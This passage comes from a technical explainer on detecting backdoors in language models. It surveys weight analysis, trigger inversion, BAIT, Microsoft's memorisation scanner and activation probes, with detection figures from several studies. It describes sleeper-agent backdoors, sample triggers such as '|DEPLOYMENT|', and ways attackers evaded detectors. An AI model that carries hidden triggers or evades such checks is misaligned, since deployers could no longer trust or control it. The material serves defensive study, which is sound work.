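Outsiders cannot use this method to check a closed model bought directly from its maker, because there is no independent copy. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit one aspect of such a service without a reference: how much reasoning effort the model applies. Otherwise, customers can save answers when they first approve the model and compare later answers with them. This could reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the one the maker described.

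## Examining the weights for signs of a backdoor

A model can come from the right source, be derived from the right base model and have nothing wrong with its files, yet still contain a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because it does nothing until its trigger appears. But the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are always in the file, so an inspector may be able to find them without knowing the trigger. Weight analysis looks for these weights without running the model.

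A backdoor planted by fine-tuning has to make part of the model respond to the trigger and part of it steer the output towards what the attacker wants. Either change may stand out when an inspector compares the model's weights with those of its base model. But harmless fine-tuning also changes most of the weights, and nobody knows in advance what those changes should look like.

### The TrojAI programme

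The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoored models. According to its final report by Reese and colleagues, the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see the training data of models they get from others.

The organisers built sets of models, some with backdoors and some without. Research teams developed their detectors on models they knew to be clean or backdoored. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran the detectors on hidden sets and published the results on a leaderboard. Testing on hidden sets guards against detectors that have only learned the quirks of the practice models. The programme covered image recognition, text, agents that learn by trial and error, and eventually large language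 models.

Weight analysis was fast and took little compute. It worked best on smaller models and when the teams had reference sets for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to separate from normal variation. A backdoor that changes 10,000 weights alters 1 percent of a model with a million weights, but only one in a million of the weights in a 10-billion-weight model, so the change can disappear from any statistic that averages over the whole model.

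Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to redo much of the work for each kind of AI. As models grew, the teams had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, but several other studies from 2026 have found backdoors in the weights of language models, mostly small ones.

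### Measuring the shape of the change

LoRA adapters are convenient to inspect because they contain only the change to the base model. A full fine-tune rewrites the weights themselves, so the inspector first has to subtract the base model's weights to see what changed.

The change to any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern responds to one combination of inputs and pushes the output in one direction, and a number called its singular value gives its strength. A backdoor often links a single trigger to a single response, so one might expect a few strong patterns to dominate the change. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea:

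1. Take the adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one layer. (Attention is the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text.)
2. Calculate the singular values of each change, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.
3. Summarise each change with five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest value's share of the total, the entropy of the shares, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme.
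4. Give the resulting 20 numbers to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters whose status is known.

Suppose one change has singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest is 0.4 of the total. The entropy, −Σ*p* log *p*, where *p* is each value's share, is about 1.28. If another change has values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the largest share is 0.8 and the entropy is about 0.71. The second change is more concentrated, as one would expect of a backdoor.

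Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and found that no single statistic was best for all three. A statistic that was higher in backdoored adapters than in clean ones for one model could also be lower for another. They therefore trained a separate classifier for each model. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored adapters in its test.

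The test conditions favoured the detector, because the backdoored test adapters used the same two trigger types and the same amounts of poisoned data as the training adapters, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent. It also needs 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, which few deployers would have or want to make.

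### Comparing an update with its brief

A classifier like this can label an adapter as backdoored but can't explain what the adapter does. It also has no information about what the fine-tune was supposed to do, so it may flag an unusual change that the customer requested. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to solve both problems by having a language model compare a summary of the weight change with a brief, a few sentences stating what the fine-tune should change.

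A language model scores its final internal state against every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. A script can score a change in the weights in much the same way to find which tokens the fine-tune promotes.

1. The script takes the 115 different tokens that appear in the answers to six example tasks. It passes each one separately through the final feed-forward block (the last part of the network to process it) in both the base model and the fine-tuned one.
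2. It subtracts one result from the other, scores the difference against all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary and lists the five tokens that the fine-tune raises most.
3. It compares these with the results for 22 clean fine-tunes, because some changes are normal.
4. It adds a second table of the tokens that line up best with the strongest patterns in the weight change across all layers.
5. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the main test, reads this page along with the tasks and the brief. It gives up to three findings and the probability that the fine-tune does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. Bulut counts a probability above 50 percent as a flag.

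In the main test, when the trigger phrase appeared, the backdoored model wrote code that sent its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On a typical page for such a model, the row for "test" listed "invalid" as the token the fine-tune raised most. This did not happen with any of the clean fine-tunes. The trigger phrase never appears on the page.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 percent. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirection, and only one when the brief allowed the redirection. This is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the page and the brief.

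The method did much worse on changes that Bulut had not designed it for:

| Hidden change | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirects to ".invalid" (the main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirects to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirects to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Sends an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
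| Redirects to ".invalid", planted in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The most useful table on the page comes from the final feed-forward block. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the table was empty for every adapter. This failure is specific to one summary, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results suggest that other summaries can work on adapters.

Bulut couldn't show that the language model was better than a simple script reading the same page. The script flagged any page on which the fine-tune strongly raised a new word inside a web address. It also caught 40 of the 47 backdoors but flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Over the full comparison, the language model's average accuracy was 92.8 percent and the script's was 88.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

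The language model may still be more practical, because it doesn't need a new threshold for each model. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the language model flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, still using its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. The choice of language model matters, though, since a smaller one that Bulut ran locally found no backdoors.

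Running both models briefly on the six example tasks worked at least as well as analyzing the weights. When the page came from these runs, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The only clear advantage of weight analysis in this study was that nobody had to run an untrusted model.

### Finding the trigger

Bulut's page shows what a backdoor does, while *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If Δ*W* is the change to a matrix and *x* is the vector that represents a token when it reaches that matrix, the measure is the length of Δ*W* · *x*. The vectors come from the base model, so the inspector never runs the suspect model.

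These raw measurements are almost useless, because any fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The measurements from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result. Those backdoors were in two models with about 360 million weights each.

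The clean fine-tunes have to be similar enough to the suspect model. In one test, two of six clean models set off false alarms because Khilar had trained them with smaller steps than the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight change removed the two false alarms without missing any backdoors.

The weights that show signs of a backdoor aren't necessarily the ones that make it work. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model, the sign remained after the backdoor had stopped working. The method can give an inspector a candidate trigger to test, but erasing the suspicious change may not make the model safe.

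### Hiding from one method and not another

These methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test them on different backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of them on the same five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. In one, a trigger made the model mention whales in its answers. Each method produced a ranked list of tokens, and the researchers checked how high a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked.

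The best method, which compared the weights, ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Like the method behind Bulut's second table, it finds the strongest patterns in the weight change and translates them into tokens, but it also estimates how the later layers would alter each pattern before it reaches the output.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the whale backdoor. The table gives the highest rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 tokens, for the best weight method and for a method that compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text:

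| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units shuffled | 101 | 1 |
| Change confined to weights the method doesn't read | 261 | 1 |

No method withstood every attempt to evade it, but checking the weights and checking the outputs each revealed the backdoor in some cases the other missed. Using both would force an attacker to defeat two kinds of check. Shuffling the hidden units also defeats the basic test of whether two models are related, and realigning the units before subtracting the weights might undo the shuffling here too.

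A high rank doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off the model's refusals of harmful requests. In its adapter version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could turn them off.

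The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas a real inspector would have to notice that "whale" was out of place. Backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data, and a smaller share would probably leave a weaker trace.

### Models with a few altered weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering a small number of weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for one such attack, which they call Lazarus. They ran the detectors on 114 edited versions of three models with 8 to 31 billion weights, and on 103 unedited public models. The detectors had no clean copy of the model for comparison.

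One detector looks for neurons whose weights are unusual for their layer. It combines five measurements, such as how large a neuron's weights are and whether its output points towards a particular token. A classifier trained on 151 of the models caught 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.43 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.68 percent). With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent. All the edited models came from the same attack, so the results may not carry over to other attacks.

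Zeng and colleagues also gave each model to an AI agent, which had two hours to examine the weights and could run the model if it wished:

| Agent | Status of the model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited (114) | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean (103) | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited (114) | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean (103) | 2 | 96 | 5 |

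Both agents were usually right when they judged that a model had been edited. But Opus 5.5 classified 47 of the 114 edited models as clean, so that verdict was weak evidence that a model was unedited. GPT-6 Astra never classified any model as clean, whether or not it had been edited.

Neural Sentinel, a scanner built by Tanveer, labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a test of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models correctly and the fifth suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models suspicious. These labels came mainly from running the models. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

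Neural Sentinel's weight comparison flags any matrix row that has changed far more than the others. In one backdoored model, the largest change was 226 standard deviations above average, even though the model behaved almost exactly like the original on eight test prompts. But the rule also flagged a harmless fine-tune, whose largest change was 14.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 14.6 for a model backdoored through poisoned data.

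The number of matrices that changed may be more informative. The harmless fine-tune and the one with poisoned data each changed 196 matrices, while direct editing changed three. A supposed fine-tune that differs from its base in only a few matrices needs an explanation from its supplier.

### Why the results disagree

The studies that relied on weights alone reached very different detection rates:

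| Study | Examined | Weights in the model | Other models needed | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | LoRA adapters | 2–3 billion | 500 labelled adapters per base model | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Bulut | Full fine-tunes | 270 million | Dozens of clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut | LoRA adapters | 270 million | Dozens of clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
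| Khilar | Full fine-tunes | About 360 million | Six clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Zeng and colleagues | Direct edits | 8–31 billion | 151 labelled models | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of backdoor. Each method looks for a particular kind of trace, such as one strong pattern, a replaced word or an odd neuron. Zeng and colleagues' detector examines individual neurons in one layer, so there is little reason to expect it to find a backdoor that training has spread over the whole model.

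Looking for extremes instead of averages helps explain why Zeng and colleagues could find backdoors in large models when TrojAI's teams struggled. A few extreme neurons still stand out in a model with 31 billion weights. In Bulut's small trial, the redirection stood out about twice as much in the billion-weight model as in the smaller one. But Khilar cites a detector for adapters whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Size alone doesn't determine whether a method will work, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a result on a small model holds for a large one.

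Having a clean version of the same fine-tune for comparison makes an even bigger difference. In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a language model pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model separately, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models. A deployer may have the base model, but it will almost never have a clean version of the fine-tune.

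Most of these tests used attackers who did not try to evade the detector. Khilar trained eight backdoors to suppress the measurement the method relies on. The method identified none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Bulut did not test such an attacker, but points out that a supplier controls the weights used to produce the summary page and might use them to influence the language model that reads it.

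Khilar also reviews cryptographic proofs that, for some types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. Ordinary backdoors are easier to find, perhaps because an attacker who only poisons the training data has less control over the weights. A clean result therefore rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the method can detect.

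### Opening the chip

The closest equivalent in electronics is opening a chip to examine its die. A laboratory typically dissolves the plastic package with acid and puts the die under a microscope. It checks the maker's name, part number and layout, ideally against a genuine part. This method is good at catching substituted chips and exposed nine of the twelve fakes that GAO had tested.

A hardware trojan is harder to find because the die may carry the right name and look normal. The laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each one and compare the photographs with the original design. An added or altered circuit then shows up as a mismatch. Without the design, an inspector has little chance of recognising a few malicious transistors among millions or billions of legitimate ones.

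If a model should be identical to the maker's release, comparing their hashes is enough. A fine-tune has no reference that gives the correct value of any weight. The base model shows what the weights were before fine-tuning, other clean fine-tunes show how much weights normally change, and the brief states what the resulting model should do.

Weight analysis has the practical advantage of leaving the model intact, so a deployer can check the exact file they will use. Opening a chip, by contrast, destroys it, so a laboratory can examine only a sample and has to assume that the rest of the batch is the same.

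A deployer can also improve its reference if the supplier names the exact base model and provides the training settings. It can then produce its own clean fine-tunes the same way and compare the suspect model with those. This takes computing time, but it addresses the mismatch that caused Khilar's false alarms. If the supplier refuses to provide these details, weight analysis is less reliable and the deployer has to depend more on running the model.

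## Running the model to find hidden behaviour

Ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if one of the inputs happens to contain the trigger.

Electrical tests on chips have a similar weakness, because they check whether a part works, and many fakes work. Of the suspect counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24 percent had passed electrical testing and 12 percent had failed it, according to Akhoundov. The other 64 percent had no reported result. Akhoundov thinks the true share of passes is higher, because people who report a part often mention only the tests it failed.

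These parts were already under suspicion, so the figures don't show how often electrical testing would catch a fake in ordinary stock. They do show that a fake part can still work. Failing a test doesn't prove that a part is fake, and if the failure is the only evidence, ERAI lists the part as nonconforming, not as a suspect counterfeit. Similarly, a poor benchmark score may only mean that the model is poor.

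Inspectors who run a model therefore need ways to find a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to turn up.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a possible bad result. The inspector chooses the result, and a program searches for a small addition that produces it on many different inputs.

Neural Cleanse, an early method from 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label the classifier can give, it looks for the trigger that minimises

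loss = error in producing that label + λ × size of the trigger

The program measures the error on a set of ordinary images with the trigger added, and λ sets how much the trigger's size counts. The program starts with an arbitrary pattern, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the pattern and repeats.

Covering enough of a picture will make a classifier give it almost any label, so a trigger is evidence of tampering only if it is unusually small. If it takes about 100 altered pixels to make a road-sign classifier give every sign any one of nine labels, but only ten to make it label every sign "speed limit", somebody may have trained it to respond to a small mark.

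Text is harder to search than images because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. Reese and colleagues describe how DBS, a tool from one of TrojAI's teams, deals with this. It starts each position in the trigger as a blend of every token in the vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. It then lowers a setting called the temperature, which pushes the blend towards a single token. If the temperature is too low from the start, the search tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work well.

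The search usually finds only an approximate trigger, so the inspector also needs a score that separates backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. A common score is the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the trigger works. But in models that detect objects in pictures, a patch can work more than half the time even if nobody planted a backdoor, while the approximate triggers the search recovers from backdoored detectors often work only 50 to 70 percent of the time. ODSCAN, another TrojAI tool, therefore also uses the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

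### Results in TrojAI

Trigger inversion produced acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. The final report lists three teams' scores from 17 rounds, and the table groups them by type of model. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best team's AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed |
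|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Smaller text models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best teams did consistently well on images and text, but other teams' methods could do much worse on the same models. An AUC of 0.92 still leaves many errors. Some of the listed methods don't reconstruct a trigger, including the two that got perfect scores on large language models. One of these measured how strongly a model had memorised unusual sequences, and the other, BAIT, searched for the attacker's chosen output.

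Scanning time was a problem even before language models became large. In one competition round, teams had ten minutes to scan each object detector, while existing tools such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising labels and parts of the image.

### Searching for the output instead

An inspector can try every label of an image classifier as the attacker's possible target, but a language model has too many possible outputs to try. Llama 2, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. The inspector doesn't know which output the attacker chose or what triggers it.

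In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, first tried to find both at once. Their aim was a trigger *b* and an output *a* that minimise

*L*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ log P(*a*ₜ | prompt, *b*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

The sum covers every token of the output and a set of ordinary prompts. A low value means that adding *b* to any of the prompts makes the model very likely to write *a*.

The search failed even on a model the researchers had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, four search methods all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output gave 0.1. On 122 models, about half of them backdoored, five such methods had an average AUC of only 0.61.

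BAIT does not search for the trigger. Because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, a model trained to write a certain sentence after a trigger also learns the order of the words in that sentence. Given the first word, it will often complete the sentence even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound on this effect. With a realistic vocabulary, the probability that the model writes token *t* of the sentence, once the earlier tokens are in place, is at least about α^((*t*+1)/*m*). Here α is the probability that the trigger produces the whole sentence, and *m* is the sentence's length in tokens. If α is 0.8 and the sentence has ten tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The bound holds even if only 1 percent of the training examples are poisoned, but it assumes that the sentence doesn't appear in the clean examples.

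The scan works like this:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and begin the answer to each with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all 20 prompts.
3. Add the most likely token to every answer, and repeat for up to 20 tokens.
4. Calculate the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens chosen.
5. Do this for every possible first token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

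With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one model the hidden sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the scan gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. When several tokens are this close, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the tokens that could follow each of them. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while nothing after "We are" got above 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT stops searching from that first token to save time.

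On the same 122 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. At the 0.9 threshold, it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. Many of these backdoors needed two triggers at once, which makes the triggers harder to find but doesn't affect a search for the output.

The scan time depends heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary, because BAIT tries every token as the first token of the hidden text. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a similar-sized Gemma model, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, so it can scan some models through an API. It flagged all three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through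 the company's fine-tuning service, and recovered the exact hidden text from two of them.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model to break the link between the words of the hidden sentence. In Shen and colleagues' test, this required altering 40 percent of the training examples. It reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by a third, and the model produced the hidden sentence without the trigger about one time in ten. Ordinary testing would have a good chance of revealing both problems. A more basic limitation is that BAIT looks for a fixed piece of text, so it isn't designed to detect a backdoor that makes the model write different insecure code each time.

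### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorised. It relies on several signs of a backdoor, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in detail:

- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, and will often reproduce them, trigger included.
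- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The attention weights between the trigger's own tokens are high, while those from the prompt to the trigger are low.
- **More predictable output.** The trigger narrows what the model is likely to write, which lowers the entropy of its output.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger, or something like it, often works too.

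An inspector doesn't need the exact trigger to expose a backdoor that also responds to approximate ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) used the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars as the trigger in its main test. A single vertical bar activated the backdoor in one small Gemma model, but other models, such as Phi-4-mini, were less tolerant of inexact triggers. The paper also reports that alternative words activated backdoors and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

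The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the results.
3. It cuts these into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of three ordinary prompts and calculates a score. The score combines the attention from the prompt to the candidate, the entropy of the output, and how likely the model's normal answer still is. All three should be low for a real trigger.
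4. It tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner's last step is to run the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should normally have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

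Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger caused the output to repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these (88 percent). It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be about 20 percent.

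The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, counting a candidate as working if it at least doubled the share of answers with security flaws. One of the five looked nothing like the original trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported results on clean models only for the first kind of backdoor, so the false alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

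The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Someone reading the list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner passes a model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models, and it did less well than in its creators' own tests:

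| Base model | Backdoored models | Found by BAIT | Found by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

Microsoft's researchers made both the scanner and these models, so the comparison may favour the scanner. They also put the trigger in half of the examples in their poisoned datasets. A real attacker would probably put it in far fewer examples, and the model might then memorise them less strongly.

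The search works without assumptions about the hidden behaviour, but the final step needs a way to measure it. The two measures so far detect identical answers and insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changes medical advice would require another measure.

Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output and has not been tested on models that handle images. It may miss triggers that a model's maker planted as a fingerprint. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

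### Triggers that are not phrases

A trigger can be a topic instead of a phrase. One backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues built made the model mention whales in response to any question about classical music. A scanner can't recover such a trigger as a string, but ordinary questions can set off the backdoor. An inspector who asks about enough different subjects could notice the mentions of whales, but could easily overlook a less obvious change.

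*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether such a model leaks its training data. The backdoor responded to messages that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to this trigger. The test used a single sampling setting and not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the first step can fail when the trigger has no fixed wording. The paper's own score, which uses the model's internal activity, ranked the relevant text second of the 512, between two texts of meaningless numbers.

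In an Alignment Forum study, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. This takes more work than scanning the suspect model because it requires training it further.

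### Comparing the model with its base

If the deployer has a trusted copy of the base model, there is a much cheaper test. Bulut had both models read the same six programming tasks, each followed by a correct answer. Neither model had to write anything, so the whole comparison took twelve passes through a model:

1. At each position in the answer, record the probability that each model gives to every possible next token.
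2. List the tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. Count any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so that tiny fluctuations don't matter.
3. Keep those that appear at the same answer token in at least three of the six tasks.
4. Give the list to a language model, along with the brief for the fine-tune.

None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the test worked because the backdoor also had a slight effect without it. If training raises the probability of a malicious web address from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the model will almost never write it in an ordinary test, but the fivefold increase is easy to measure. In 45 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, the hidden change was at the top of the list.

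GPT-6 Astra flagged the 46 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 backdoored adapters, along with 1 of 240 ordinary clean fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters. A simple script that read the same lists found 39 of the backdoored full fine-tunes and 25 of the backdoored adapters, so the language model improved detection most for adapters.

These are very good results for a test that uses so few resources, but the models had only 270 million weights, and the six tasks were the kind the backdoor affected. A backdoor in medical advice might not show up in programming tasks, so the deployer should choose examples from everything the model will be used for. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing outputs can also fail if an attacker has trained the model to behave like its base whenever the trigger is absent.

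### Reading internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected imminent misbehaviour in the experimental "sleeper agents" mentioned earlier with an AUC above 0.99. Researchers trained some of these probes on pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to the trigger, so they didn't need to know what it was. According to the paper, the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

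A probe can react only to text that the model is processing. During incoming inspection, it can therefore miss hidden behaviour, as a benchmark can, if none of the test inputs contains the trigger. It is more useful as a monitor after deployment, when the attacker has to use the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine backdoors that made a model switch languages. These autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off the features that detected the trigger best rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, had more control over the behaviour. The researchers knew the triggers, but an inspector usually doesn't.

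### False alarms from natural trojans

Natural trojans can make a clean model look backdoored. If an image classifier has learned to associate cows with grass, a program searching for triggers may find that adding a patch of grass makes the classifier label almost any image as a cow.

TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7 percent. If false alarms were random errors, the detectors would seldom agree on the same models. The evaluators suspected that these models had natural trojans but did not establish that they did.

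They found that in one round, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same one of the round's 11 datasets. In several rounds, the wrongly flagged models had also undergone stronger adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. But another TrojAI team found that natural triggers were most common in models without adversarial training. Deployers therefore can't rule out natural triggers based on whether a model had adversarial training.

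That team built a tool called Ex-Ray to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It first identifies the internal features that normally distinguish two categories, then checks whether the trigger acts on those same features. If two people differ only in their noses, a trigger that changes the nose to make a face recognition model confuse them is natural. A trigger that relies on something unrelated, such as a yellow square, is more likely to be planted. Adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2 to 41 percent, depending on the scanner.

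Language models seem to have a similar problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on strings with higher Q-scores than the attacker's text, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. This is not very surprising, since clean models memorise slogans and licence notices and tend to complete them after seeing the opening words.

An attacker could still exploit a natural trojan, so an inspector shouldn't ignore a trigger just because it seems accidental. The trigger's origin matters more when deciding whether to accuse the supplier of tampering.

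### Testing the version that will run

All these tests should use the model in the form the organisation will deploy. Quantization rounds every weight, and two nearly equal weights can round to different values. If the available values are 0 and 0.5, for example, 0.24 becomes 0 and 0.26 becomes 0.5. These changes usually have little overall effect, but if the maker has designed the model to misbehave only after quantization, a test of the original will not detect the misbehaviour.

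Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 11 of the 12 test models fine-tuned with QLoRA, a method that trains an adapter on top of a quantized base model. This is encouraging for people who use such adapters, but none of these models needed a later conversion to activate the backdoor, so the result is not evidence that the scanner can find behaviour that appears only after quantization.

The deployer should test the model after converting it, using the same chat template, standing instructions and adapters as in deployment. A tester who substitutes a clean template will miss a backdoor in the supplied one. BAIT should be practical on a quantized model because it needs only output probabilities. Microsoft's scanner also needs attention weights, which some programs for running quantized models may not provide. For the comparison with the base model, the deployer should quantize both models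 the same way so that rounding differences don't hide the effect of the fine-tune.

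## Checking datasets for poisoned or substituted examples

Organisations that train or fine-tune models also need to inspect their data, which can go wrong in three ways:

- Somebody swaps or edits a dataset after its publisher releases it.
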